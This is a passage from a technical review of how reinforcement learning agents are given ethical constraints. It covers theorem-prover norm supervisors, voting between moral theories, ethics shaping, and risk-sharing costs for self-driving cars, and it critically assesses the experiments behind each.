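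The sample was small, and the task favored the method that uses a tolerance, because a tolerance can directly express a limit such as "at most once on average." A reward weight is poorly suited to setting this limit, since the number of violations jumps as the weight crosses a threshold. The comparison would have been fairer to the reward method if the norm had allowed no exceptions.

### A theorem prover in the control loop

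Both methods described so far need designers to decide in advance which situations are bad. In 2021, Emery Neufeld, a computer scientist at TU Wien, and colleagues published a more flexible filter called the normative supervisor. It expresses norms in a "defeasible" deontic logic, in which a more specific or more important rule can override a general one.

Britain's ban on crossing a solid white line, with its exception for passing cyclists doing 10 mph or less, is a convenient example. In a simplified notation, where O means "obligatory" and P means "permitted":

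$$r_1:\ \text{solid line} \Rightarrow O(\neg\,\text{cross})$$

$$r_2:\ \text{solid line},\ \text{slow cyclist},\ \text{clear road} \Rightarrow P(\text{cross})$$

$$r_2 > r_1$$

The last line gives the exception priority. When a slow cyclist appears, the two rules would contradict each other in ordinary logic, but in defeasible logic the second defeats the first. The ban applies again when the cyclist speeds up.

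At each step, the supervisor translates the current situation into facts and combines them with the norms, and a theorem prover works out which actions are allowed. The agent then takes the allowed action that its trained policy rates highest:

$$a = \arg\max_{a \in L(s)} Q(s,a)$$

L(s) is the set of lawful actions in situation s, and Q(s, a) is the learned estimate of the reward that action a will lead to. The car takes the action in L(s) with the highest Q(s, a). Suppose the policy rates overtaking at 6 and waiting at 0. If the car is behind a cyclist doing 15 mph, the prover rules out overtaking, so the car waits. If the cyclist is doing 8 mph and the road is clear, the prover allows overtaking and the car overtakes. If no action is lawful, the designers need a fallback, such as picking the least serious violation.

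The supervisor was tested in the arcade game Pac-Man, where the player normally earns extra points by eating ghosts. A "vegan" version forbids eating them. The supervisor overruled the trained policy only when the policy's chosen move would break a norm. The prover can also show which rules led to a verdict, which is the kind of justification the Andersons wanted. The game is a limited test of ethical behavior, but the norms were easy to change between tests without retraining the policy.

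Svegliato and colleagues criticise run-time filters of this general kind for considering only the next step. A Pac-Man policy trained to chase ghosts will keep chasing them, and the filter intervenes only when the next move would eat one. By then the agent may be trapped in a corridor with no permitted move left. A car could likewise begin a lawful overtake and, a few seconds later, have no way to finish it without breaking a rule.

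One remedy is to use the prover during training as well, as Neufeld (2022) did to determine which actions to punish. The prover applies a single set of written norms to each situation, so designers don't have to list every bad combination of situation and action by hand. An agent trained this way can learn to anticipate norm violations several steps ahead and avoid them.

Some norms still didn't fit this kind of training. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) analysed these limits and added violation counting so that agents could learn a wider range of norm systems. By 2026, researchers using this approach had moved to deep neural networks, which learned difficult norms in Pac-Man.

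### Voting between moral theories

All of these methods assume that designers know which principles they want. Philosophers disagree about ethics, so in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) give each moral theory a credence, the probability that it is correct, and a score for each action in each situation.

The obvious approach is to multiply each theory's scores by its credence and add them up. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. The agent can push a large man onto the track to stop the trolley, switch it to a side track where it will hit two people, or do nothing. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed. The simplified deontology in the paper counts only harm that the agent causes, and it rates pushing someone much worse than switching the track.

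| Action | Utilitarian score | Deontological score |
|---|---|---|
| Push the large man | −1 | −4 |
| Switch to the side track | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −5 | 0 |

With equal credences, the agent's decision depends on an arbitrary choice of units. The totals are −2.5, −1.5 and −2.5, so the agent switches the track. Multiplying all the utilitarian scores by ten doesn't change what a utilitarian prefers, but it changes the totals to −7, −10.5 and −25, so the agent pushes the man.

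Ecoffet and Lehman propose two voting systems to avoid this. In *variance voting*, the agent subtracts each theory's average score and divides by the typical spread of its scores:

$$\text{vote}_i(a) = \frac{Q_i(a) - m_i}{d_i}$$

Q_i(a) is the learned estimate of how well action a and everything after it will satisfy theory i, and m_i is the average of these estimates over the available actions. The spread d_i comes from all the situations the agent encounters, but it is easy to calculate by hand when there is only one decision. The agent multiplies each theory's vote by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and takes the action with the highest total.

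In the trolley example, the utilitarian votes become 0.98, 0.39 and −1.37, and the deontological votes become −1.37, 0.39 and 0.98. Switching wins as long as the credence in utilitarianism is between 25% and 75%. Multiplying one theory's scores by ten doesn't change the votes, because the spread also grows tenfold.

In *Nash voting*, each theory gets the same budget of votes for an episode, and a separate program for each theory learns how to use them. The action with the largest credence-weighted vote wins. When there is only one decision, each program puts all its votes on its preferred action, so the action preferred by the theory with more credence is chosen whether one person or a hundred are on the track. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row, the programs began to save votes for the more serious case. In the three-way dilemma, Nash voting almost never chose the compromise of switching.

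Variance voting has its own flaw, in that adding an option neither theory would choose can change the agent's decision. In the classic trolley dilemma, with five people on the main track and one on the side track, an agent with 60% credence in utilitarianism switches the track. Suppose the agent can also press a button that triggers a "doomsday", which utilitarianism scores at −300 and deontology at −10. The −300 widens the spread of the utilitarian scores so much that, after normalization, the utilitarian gap between the original two options shrinks from 2 to about 0.03. The deontological gap shrinks only to 0.22, so the agent now lets the five people die.

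Nash voting ignored the button in the paper's experiments. Ecoffet and Lehman connect the trade-off to the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. Arrow proved that no deterministic voting system can always respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options unless one voter decides everything. Ecoffet and Lehman leave the choice of system to the designer. For a car or a care robot, the doomsday flaw looks like the more serious one because some awful option, such as driving into a wall, is almost always available.

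These experiments used tiny grids and scores that the researchers wrote themselves. Still, they show that the verdict on a dilemma can depend as much on the voting rule and the list of options as on the ethical theories, a point that a purely philosophical discussion could easily miss.

### Learning from what people do

Writing scores for every moral theory is a lot of work, and people may be able to supply the principles just by behaving normally. Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, assume that most human behaviour is ethical, whatever the person is trying to do. They look for actions that people almost never take or nearly always take, and adjust the agent's reward to match:

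$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if the agent favours } a \text{ more than people do, and people almost never do it} \\ +c_p D & \text{if the agent favours } a \text{ less than people do, and people usually do it} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The agent receives H on top of its ordinary reward. The constant c_n sets the strength of the penalty, and c_p sets the strength of the bonus. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Here it compares the agent's choices with people's.

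Suppose people walk around a baby on the floor 95% of the time, and a half-trained robot goes straight over it 80% of the time. The divergence is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.05) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.95), or about 1.9, so the penalty for going over the baby is about 1.9 times c_n. Once the robot goes over the baby only 10% of the time, the divergence is about 0.02 and the penalty has almost disappeared.

Wu and Lin ran three tests:

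- **Grab a Milk.** A robot crosses a 10 × 10 room to fetch milk. Sixteen babies are in the room, five of them crying. Walking through a quiet baby's square hurts the baby, and walking through a crying baby's square comforts it. The ordinary reward covers only speed. With ethics shaping, the robot hurt fewer babies and comforted more.
- **Driving and Avoiding.** A car on a busy road should avoid injured cats as well as other cars. With ethics shaping it hit far fewer cats, and there was no significant change in collisions with cars.
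- **Driving and Rescuing.** The same car should pick up elderly people with dementia who have wandered into traffic. It rescued many more of them. Its ordinary reward fell slightly because it had to change lanes more often.

In the milk test, the robot comforted more babies than the humans whose behaviour it learned from. Those humans comforted crying babies only when they happened to be next to one, whereas the robot learned to plan a route past several.

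The "humans" in all three tests were computer programs. In the milk test, they wandered at random but followed the researchers' rules about babies 95% of the time. The experiments therefore show that an agent can recover ethical rules from behaviour that contains them. They don't address the harder question of whether real human behaviour contains such rules.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues object that a system that learns from people may pick up their habits rather than what is ethical. This objection applies especially to ethics shaping, which treats common behaviour as right and rare behaviour as wrong. If most drivers speed on an empty road, a car would earn a bonus for speeding. If few people stop to help a stranger with a flat tyre, stopping could earn a penalty.

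### Should programmers choose the numbers?

Most designers of ethical rewards choose the numbers themselves and adjust them by trial and error. Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a one-minute delay in delivering medicine should incur a penalty of 10 points rather than 50. They suggest taking the values from mathematical models that experts in the field already use.

They compared the two approaches for a drone in three situations, each with five simulated maps. One programmer wrote and tuned five reward functions for every situation. The alternative was a single reward based on a published model:

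| Situation | Model used for the reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping aid after a disaster | Predicted deaths, people affected and damage costs, multiplied together | Covered more total need than the average hand-set reward on four maps out of five, but some hand-set rewards did better |
| Flying over a game reserve | Predicted disturbance to predator and prey populations | No disturbance on any map; the hand-set agents often disturbed wildlife |
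| Delivering a defibrillator | Chance of surviving a cardiac arrest | Equalled the best hand-set rewards |

The defibrillator model shows what experts can add. It estimates the chance of survival as 0.549 t^(−0.584), where t is the delay in minutes. Survival falls from 37% after two minutes to 21% after five and 14% after ten, so an early minute of delay matters far more than a late one. A fixed penalty per minute doesn't reflect this. But the drone only had to take the shortest route, which it learned just as well with a penalty of one point per square.

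Rigley and colleagues conclude that modelled rewards are more consistent than hand-set ones, but their comparison probably favours modelled rewards. For disaster aid and the defibrillator, the researchers scored the drones with the same models that had supplied the modelled reward, so one drone was tested on what it had been trained to do. The averages for hand-set rewards also include the programmer's early attempts, whereas a real programmer would keep only the best one. The wildlife result is the most convincing, because an ecological model can reveal indirect effects that a programmer wouldn't think of.

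Models also contain moral choices. In the disaster formula, predicted damage costs rise with an area's wealth, so that term gives richer areas a stronger claim to aid. Multiplying damage costs by deaths is another choice that disaster statistics can't justify. An expert model can estimate the consequences better, but somebody still has to decide how much each one matters.

### How often do researchers name a moral theory?

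Vishwanath and colleagues found that researchers generally don't train reinforcement learning agents to follow a specific moral theory, such as utilitarianism or divine command theory. Their review searched for work on reinforcement learning and machine ethics published before January 2024, and they narrowed the 605 results to a few dozen (they report both 62 and 48).

The reviewers sorted the works by the ethical theory that seemed to influence each one most. They classed 12 as deontological, 11 as consequentialist and 4 as virtue ethics, while 13 rely on the values of human experts and 5 fit none of these groups. A couple of works appear in two groups. These labels are mostly the reviewers' own. They generally counted a work as consequentialist if it did not mention rules or norms. This is understandable because reinforcement learning maximises a total, but it makes the field look more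 committed to consequentialism than it is.

Most of the works also did not specify whose ethics the agent should follow. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", in which methods come to reflect the moral intuitions of their developers. They had trouble seeing what was ethical about some of the tasks, such as a robot chef learning to cook meals that its owner would like, which is a matter of personal preference.

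Designing an agent without an ethical theory is sometimes acceptable. People who disagree about utilitarianism can still agree that a robot shouldn't throw rubbish at anyone, and a written norm against it is easier to test than a theory. But when a reward contains an unstated judgement, such as how bad property damage is compared with injury, nobody outside the project can tell what the agent was supposed to learn.

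### What remains in the finished system

The methods differ in whether the finished agent still has access to the principle when it acts:

| Method | What designers provide | What the finished agent consults |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted ethical reward | Penalties, bonuses and a weight | No principle |
| Ethically compliant decision process | A constraint on policies | No principle, unless it keeps the planning program and replans |
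| Normative supervisor at run time | Norms and their priorities | The norms, at every step |
| Normative supervisor in training only | Norms and their priorities | No principle |
| Voting between theories | Scores and credences | Learned estimates for each theory, and the credences |
| Ethics shaping | Records of human behaviour | No principle |

Driving agents trained with an ethical cost and language models trained on moral rewards belong with the first row. If Britain changed how slowly a cyclist must be moving before drivers may cross a white line to pass, engineers would have to retrain such a driving agent, whereas with a run-time supervisor they would edit one rule.

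Svegliato and colleagues present their method as a way to build explicit ethical agents. That description fits a car that carries the planning program. A car that carries only the resulting list of actions is closer to Moor's cash machine, even though the list came from a moral constraint.

Voting falls somewhere between implicit and explicit ethics. The agent uses networks that estimate how well each action satisfies each theory, and those estimates can be wrong. Ecoffet and Lehman also note that once the spreads of the theories' scores have settled, the vote amounts to training a single network on a weighted sum of those scores. An agent that compares moral theories at every step could therefore behave identically to one that contains none. The practical difference would appear when the designers changed how much credence they gave each theory. The voting agent would not need retraining,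 because its networks can take the credences as an input.

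## Do ethical costs change how trained driving policies behave?

A driving policy trained with an ethical cost doesn't apply an explicit principle once training ends, so researchers have to observe its driving to find out whether it learned one. Li and Okhrin ran probably the most direct test so far. They trained some agents to limit the risk to everyone on the road and others to limit only the risk to their own car, then compared both with an agent trained on just the ordinary driving reward. In their best system, the agents trained on everyone's risk put other people in the least danger, but the agents trained only on their own risk achieved most of the same improvement over the ordinary agent.

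### From a possible crash to a number

In Li and Okhrin's full system, EthicAR, a network chooses a target speed, a sideways position and a time of up to two seconds for reaching them. Conventional software then turns these targets into steering and acceleration. During training, a program estimates the risk that each plan poses to each nearby road user. It multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm and keeps the highest value over the course of the plan.

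Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, supplied the harm estimate, which they fitted to American crash records. It depends on how much the crash changes a person's speed:

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,u}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad H_A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v_A - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here m_A and m_B are the masses of the two road users, and u is their relative speed, which depends on their individual speeds and the angle between their paths. The constants c₀, c₁ and c_area come from the crash data. H is roughly the probability of a serious injury. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately ignored property damage and personal characteristics such as age and gender.

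Suppose a 1,500 kg car at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) hits a 75 kg pedestrian who is crossing at 1.5 m/s. The pedestrian's speed changes by 13.4 m/s and the car's by 0.7 m/s. With Li and Okhrin's constants for a side impact, the harm is 0.14 to the pedestrian and 0.016 to the people in the car. The formula never reaches zero, so the car's occupants would score about 0.015 even if its speed didn't change.

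To estimate the probability of a collision, the program first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their predicted paths. If they wouldn't, the probability is zero. If they would, Li and Okhrin's formula simplifies to

$$P = e^{-D^2/2}$$

D is the distance between the two positions, measured in units of the prediction's uncertainty. P is 0.61 when D is 1 and 0.14 when D is 2. When D is zero, P is 1 however uncertain the prediction was, so P is better understood as a danger score than as a probability. Because of the overlap check, a plan predicted to clear a cyclist by 10 cm has zero cost.

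### Three principles for sharing risk

EthicAR's cost combines three principles that Geisslinger and colleagues had proposed for distributing risk. For n road users with risks R₁ to Rₙ and possible harms H₁ to Hₙ, they are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i, \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} |R_i - R_j|, \qquad J_M = \big(\max_i H_i\big)^{\gamma}$$

J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk, which a utilitarian would want to minimise. J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between two road users. J_M, the maximin principle, is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this principle to John Rawls's theory of justice. The exponent γ is at least 1 and reduces the weight of the maximin term. Li and Okhrin multiplied each of the three terms by 3.33 and added the results. For the selfish agents, they used 10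 times the average risk to the agent's own car.

The principles can conflict. The following example uses invented risks, includes only a cyclist and the occupants of the car behind, and sets γ to 1.

| Manoeuvre | Cyclist's risk | Occupants' risk | Average | Difference | Worst harm | Ethical cost | Selfish cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass close to the cyclist | 0.018 | 0.001 | **0.0095** | 0.017 | 0.9 | 3.09 | **0.01** |
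| Pass wide, near oncoming traffic | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.0105 | **0.003** | 0.9 | 3.04 | 0.12 |
| Brake hard with a car close behind | 0 | 0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | **0.1** | **0.43** | 0.20 |

A different manoeuvre scores best on each principle. The wide pass scores best on equality because it leaves the cyclist and the occupants with similar risks, even though its average risk is the highest. But braking has the lowest ethical cost, almost entirely because of the worst-harm term, which accounts for 3.00 of the 3.09 points for passing close. That term would be just as large if the chance of hitting the cyclist were one in a million. Weighting the three formulas equally therefore doesn't give the principles equal influence.

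### How the agents trained

Li and Okhrin trained the agents in a simulator on 1,300 traffic scenes that Waymo, the self-driving company, had recorded in six American cities. They tested the agents on 75 scenes held back from training. The agents received exact positions and speeds for up to eight nearby vehicles and four pedestrians or cyclists, so the experiment did not test perception.

The standard agent had no risk cost, only the ordinary crash penalties, which already favoured pedestrians and cyclists slightly. Two other agents had a cost subtracted from their reward, the ethical cost for one and the selfish cost for the other. EthicAR instead held the cost below a limit of 0.6, 0.75 or 1.0, and Li and Okhrin trained an ethical and a selfish version at each limit.

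Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the cost was close to zero most of the time. EthicAR therefore stores its past experiences and trains more often on those where its predictions of reward or cost were badly wrong. With the ethical cost and a limit of 1.0, only the full system met its limit during training. A version that didn't prioritise these experiences exceeded it, as did a version whose network had no memory of previous moments.

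### The fall in risk

The standard agent's average risk to others was 0.398, and the risk to its own car was 0.082. All the agents with a risk cost had much lower risks. The ethical agent posed less risk to others than the standard agent, and the last column shows how much of that reduction the selfish agent also achieved.

| Agent | Risk to others, selfish | Risk to others, ethical | Own risk, selfish | Own risk, ethical | Share of the fall that the selfish agent achieved |
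|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EthicAR, limit 0.6 | 0.099 | 0.071 | 0.041 | 0.029 | 91% |
| EthicAR, limit 0.75 | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 78% |
| EthicAR, limit 1.0 | 0.119 | 0.099 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 93% |
| Cost subtracted from the reward | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.040 | 0.045 | 97.5% |

At the strictest limit, for example, the selfish agent lowered the risk to others by 0.299, which is 91% of the ethical agent's reduction of 0.327.

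Li and Okhrin suggest that a car that drives more smoothly to reduce its own risk also creates fewer hazards for others. A simpler reason is that the formulas multiply the same collision probability by two different harms to get the risk to the car and the risk to the cyclist, so a policy that lowers the probability lowers both risks. The occupants' harm also never reaches zero, so a selfish agent still incurs some penalty for a plan that would kill a pedestrian and barely dent the car.

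The ethical cost left others with 28% less risk than the selfish cost did at the strictest limit, and 44% less at the middle limit. But most of the large improvement over the standard agent came from penalizing risk at all, so a comparison with that agent alone would give the ethical principles too much credit.

The standard agent also lacked EthicAR's limit and selective practice, so the two differed in more than their cost. The agents in the last row of the table used the same learning method as the standard agent and differed only in the cost. For them, the ethical cost added almost nothing (0.158 against 0.164).

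### Was the ethical agent only more cautious?

General caution explains EthicAR's results at least as well as a fairer sharing of risk does. At the two stricter limits, the ethical agent's own car faced less risk than the selfish agent's, even though the selfish agent's only purpose was to protect its own car.

Li and Okhrin conclude that cooperative driving benefits everyone. That may be true, but the way they set the limits could also explain their result. The ethical and selfish costs are on different scales. In the invented example, passing close to the cyclist has an ethical cost of 3.09 and a selfish cost of 0.01. A limit of 0.6 would probably restrict the ethical agent much more than the selfish one, and an agent under a stricter limit will tend to drive more carefully in general. To separate the two explanations, researchers could tighten the selfish agent's limit until both agents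 finished their trips equally fast, then compare the risk each poses to others.

The gap between the two kinds of agent was also fairly unstable. At the strictest limit, the risk to others was 0.071 ± 0.074 for the ethical agent and 0.099 ± 0.070 for the selfish one, so each ± value is more than twice the difference. If the ± values are standard deviations over the 75 scenes, the difference is about 2.4 standard errors, which would be reasonable evidence that these two trained networks behave differently. At a limit of 1.0, it is about 1.3 standard errors. Neither figure is much evidence of whether a new pair of training runs would give the same result.

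The weaker systems suggest that an ethical cost might not reduce the risk to others. Li and Okhrin also trained selfish and ethical versions of two weaker agents, one without selective practice and one without memory, at all three cost limits. In five of those six comparisons, the selfish version put others at less risk. Across all ten pairs in the experiment, the ethical version put others at less risk in five. Li and Okhrin attribute the reversals to ineffective training, and their training curves support this, since the weaker systems missed their cost limits. Even so, a car trained slightly badly with an ethical cost could be more dangerous to others than a selfish one.

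Tighter limits did not reliably help the selfish version of EthicAR either. Its risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 and then fell to 0.099 as the limit tightened from 1.0 to 0.6. The ethical version did improve at every step.

### Grading with the training formula

Li and Okhrin scored the test drives with the same risk formula that supplied the training cost. An agent could therefore score well partly by learning the formula's peculiarities, such as giving no weight to near misses. They also counted moments when a collision was less than two seconds away and the risk to others exceeded 0.25. At the strictest limit, the ethical version of EthicAR had three such moments, the selfish version had more, and the standard agent had the most. Time to collision is a more independent measure, but the other half of this test still relies on the risk formula. The August 2025 version of the paper,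 the source of all these figures, doesn't give the total number of crashes or completed trips for the 75 scenes.

In November 2025, Li and Okhrin revised the paper and retitled it *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving*. The new abstract reports 25–45% fewer conflicts at matched task success, with comfort within 5%, across two benchmarks and five random seeds. Matching on task success and repeating the training address two of the weaknesses in the earlier comparison. The abstract does not report how much of the reduction a selfish cost would also have produced, and that figure is needed to attribute the reduction to the ethical cost.

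### The cyclist scene

In the scene with a cyclist and dense oncoming traffic, the car started 3.2 seconds from hitting the cyclist, and all the agents first moved sideways off the collision course. The full ethical agent then stayed behind the cyclist, while the standard agent and the two weaker ethical agents tried to overtake. The risk the full ethical agent posed to others never exceeded about 0.1.

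Li and Okhrin point out that their cost gives cyclists no special priority. The harm formula still has much of the effect of such a priority, because the lighter road user in a collision undergoes most of the change in speed.

The scene is a good illustration, but the comparison leaves out the selfish version of EthicAR. If that agent had also stayed behind the cyclist, avoiding oncoming traffic and protecting the cyclist would explain the result equally well. The two failed ethical agents show only that good training was necessary.

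Three other scenes have the same gap. In one, the agent's car has right of way on a main road and another car pulls out in front of it. The standard agent and the ethical agent without selective practice both hit that car, while the full ethical agent gives way. Giving way is considerate, but a purely self-interested driver would also do it to avoid a crash.

### Planners that weigh everyone's risk on the road

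Geisslinger and colleagues designed their principles for a planner that applies them at run time. It generates many possible paths, estimates the risk each poses to each road user, sets aside any path above a maximum acceptable risk if a better one exists, and takes the path with the lowest combined cost for risk, comfort and progress. The planner has no trained driving policy, although it uses a neural network to predict where other people will go.

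It also includes a principle of responsibility, which Li and Okhrin left out. This principle gives less weight to a road user who caused the danger. A pedestrian who ran into the road to make the car stop would get less weight, but never zero. Geisslinger and colleagues concede that a planner can't distinguish such a person from someone fleeing danger.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared ethical, selfish and risk-blind planners in 2,000 simulated scenarios. They left out the responsibility principle because the simulated road users never reacted to the car. Among the 100 highest risks, the ethical planner exposed its own car to about as much risk as the selfish one did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Although the ethical planner did better on estimated risk, which it was built to minimise, the total harm to other road users from crashes in the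 simulation was about the same for both planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes.

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that this planner uses only the information available to its own car. A car that cuts in from a lorry's blind spot may detect that the gap is safe, but the lorry driver doesn't know that. They also say that Geisslinger's risk measure ignores differences in how badly a crash would hurt each party. The second objection seems mistaken, because the harm formula includes both masses.

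Tolksdorf and colleagues' own planner estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do next. It can minimise the risk to the car (egoistic), the risk to others (altruistic) or the average of the two (collective). They ran it in 683 simulated scenarios, 547 of them at T-junctions. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting cut the risk to each other road user by 8.4–22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5–8.7%. The altruistic setting had the highest total risk, because it put the car in much more danger without protecting others much better than the collective setting did.

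This is a cleaner test of whose risk should count than the EthicAR experiment, because the planner was the same throughout and averaging the two risks kept them on a common scale. The results also look more like a real ethical choice. The egoistic car was safest for itself, as one would expect of a working optimiser, and protecting others made the car less safe. At a T-junction, for instance, the egoistic car turned left ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the collective car stopped to let it pass.

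Considering other people did not always make the planner more timid. In a merging scene where others could easily predict its movements, the collective car sped up and took a narrow gap. When others were less certain of its movements, it slowed down and waited for a larger gap. Greater caution alone would not explain this difference. The evidence is weaker because Tolksdorf and colleagues set the uncertainty levels by hand, the other vehicles did not react, and the planner was again scored on the quantity it minimised.

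### What a trained policy does when some people don't count

EthicAR's selfish agents protected cyclists as a side effect, because they were penalized for every collision. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained three driving methods with no penalty for hitting other road users. A crash with another vehicle still ended the practice drive, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist did not.

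Of the three methods compared, one rewarded smooth driving and produced a policy that drove forward as fast as it could and largely disregarded everyone. Another took its reward from a fixed written goal about car accidents. Its policy collided with vulnerable road users about 608 times during training, the most of the three, because the goal did not generalise from cars to pedestrians and cyclists. The paper's own method, which uses a vision-language model (a network that interprets images and text together) during training, protected vulnerable road users best.

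A policy trained selfishly may learn to protect people whom its designers never mentioned, but only if hitting them reduces its reward. If those collisions carry no penalty, learning to avoid cars may not teach it to avoid those people. The experiment is deliberately extreme, since no company would train a car this way, but a reward that covers some kinds of road user poorly can have the same effect on a smaller scale.

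### Traffic rules as penalties

In *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*, Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) compared driving learned with and without penalties for breaking traffic rules. They simulated 40 cars, all controlled by the same network, on a small grid of roads without traffic lights. A car's reward at each step was its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus one point for each rule it was breaking. The rules were to slow down at junctions, to leave enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, and to keep to the right-hand lane when it was free.

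The penalties were large compared with the reward for speed. At each step, a car crossing a junction at the maximum speed of 50 earned 1 point for speed and lost 1 as a penalty, for a total of 0. At a speed of 10, the fastest that the rule allowed, it earned 0.2. Crashes carried no separate penalty, but a crashed car stood still and earned nothing for a while.

Talamini and colleagues repeated the training 20 times. The cars trained with rules had fewer collisions and drove more slowly. Their average speeds were also more similar, which the researchers describe as a kind of equality among drivers. When the researchers varied the number of cars from 10 to 80, collisions among the cars trained without rules kept rising as traffic increased. The cars trained with rules had far fewer collisions, but beyond a certain number of cars the roads became congested, and adding more did not increase the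 total distance travelled.

The safer driving continued after training, when the cars no longer received penalties. A written norm can therefore shape a policy that doesn't contain it. But these were safety rules, and the comparison group had little reason to avoid crashes except lost time. A group with a direct crash penalty might have closed much of the gap. Talamini and colleagues say that the ethical problems of self-driving cars are separate from their study. The more even speeds are perhaps the most interesting result for the ethical question, because the reward did not include fairness.

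### Learning ethics from two raters

Designers can also ask people which action is better and train on the answers, instead of writing the ethical cost themselves. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues tried this in *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) for emergencies where braking can't prevent a crash. Their network would take over from the ordinary driving system and choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right.

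The researchers wrote 200 scenarios, using 160 for training and 40 for testing. Each scenario was a list of 40 numbers, such as the car's speed and how many pedestrians stood in each possible path, and required a single decision. The study involved no driving, real or simulated. A rule book gave a "utilitarian" answer, which was the action that would hit the fewest pedestrians, and a "Kantian" answer, which was always to stay on course.

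Two college students with no training in ethics then compared pairs of actions and said which was more ethical. A second network, the reward model, learned to score actions so that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

where R_A and R_B are the two scores. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that a rater will choose A 73% of the time. These learned scores made up 70% of the reward for the driving decisions, and basic safety terms made up the rest.

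| Version | Training signal | Agreement with the rule book |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Raters' preferences and safety terms | 42.5% on the test scenarios |
| Utilitarian | Designers' reward only | 90.3% at its peak |
| Kantian | Used as a check on the software | Learned to stay on course every time |

The Kantian version shows very little about ethics, as Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge, because a program that ignored the scenario entirely would get every answer right. (Many Kantians would also be surprised to learn that their theory forbids steering.)

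The utilitarian result is hard to interpret. Swerving left was the right answer in half of the 200 scenarios, but the network trained on preferences never chose it. A program that always swerved left would have agreed with the rule book more often. Mbrice and colleagues argue that the network accurately learned what people value. They say the raters preferred inaction or self-sacrifice to redirecting harm to someone else, a pattern psychologists have often found.

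This explanation is open to doubt. A dislike of intervening doesn't obviously explain why the network would swerve right but never left. The rule book counted only pedestrians, so sacrificing the car's passengers to spare pedestrians should usually have complied with it. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the preferences, an ordinary technical failure that could have produced the same result. With only two raters, nobody can tell a widespread moral intuition from one student's habit, and the researchers don't claim that their finding generalises.

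The 90.3% figure shows that a network can learn a simple ethical rule when the reward expresses it directly. But identifying the path with the fewest pedestrians from a list of counts is much easier than driving so that the emergency never arises.

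## What does training for safety alone leave undecided?

Training for safety is meant to prevent such emergencies, and it often protects other people as well. Li and Okhrin's selfish agents, for example, achieved most of the ethical agents' reduction in risk to others. A car that avoids crashes also avoids hitting people, whether or not its training objective explicitly includes their safety.

This works only under certain conditions. Suppose a risky manoeuvre would earn the policy g extra points, a crash would cost it K points, and training has led the network to act as if the chance of a crash were p. The policy holds back if

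$$pK > g$$

A cyclist benefits only if training penalizes the policy for hitting cyclists, as the selfish training did. Training must also have included similar situations, or p may be badly wrong, and K must be large enough to outweigh the gain. Even then, the inequality only compares a risky option with a safe one. If no option is safe, it doesn't determine who should bear the harm.

### The size of the penalty

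Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*, trained three driving policies that differ only in their penalties. They wanted a range of driving styles to test a program that generates dangerous traffic scenes. Each policy earned 1 point for reaching its goal and lost a fixed amount for a collision or for leaving the road. The policies trained on 10,000 scenes from Waymo's recorded traffic. In the test below, one policy drove all the cars in a scene.

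| Policy | Penalty | Collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.1 | 4.4% | 0.6% | 95.6% |
| Normal | 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 99.5% |
| Cautious | 3.0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

A collision penalty of 0.1 justifies accepting up to a 10% chance of a collision to improve the chance of reaching the goal by one percentage point, while a penalty of 3.0 justifies at most a third of a percent for the same improvement. Caution does not seem to have had a downside here, since the cautious cars also reached their goals most often. But each scene lasted only nine seconds and the reward did not penalize delay, so the test would hardly show whether a car held up traffic.

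The penalty also affected the safety of other people's cars. Wu and colleagues put a conventional rule-based car into recorded scenes, with the trained policies driving the traffic around it. The rule-based car collided in 3.8% of runs among aggressive cars and 0.7% among cautious ones. In both cases it was at fault, meaning it drove into something front first, in only about 0.1% of runs. Whoever sets a penalty of 0.1 therefore also puts at risk other road users, who have no say in the choice.

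Penalties for collisions also leave out near misses. In scenes that Wu and colleagues generated to provoke trouble, the normal policy reached its goal about 90% of the time or more. But it came within three seconds of a collision in up to 14% of runs, more often than two rule-based planners did. They conclude that it reached its goals mostly through near misses, but 14% seems too low to support that. Their measure does capture danger that the car created, because it counts only the car's own speed towards others. A cyclist would probably find a pass like that inconsiderate, but the policy receives no penalty for it.

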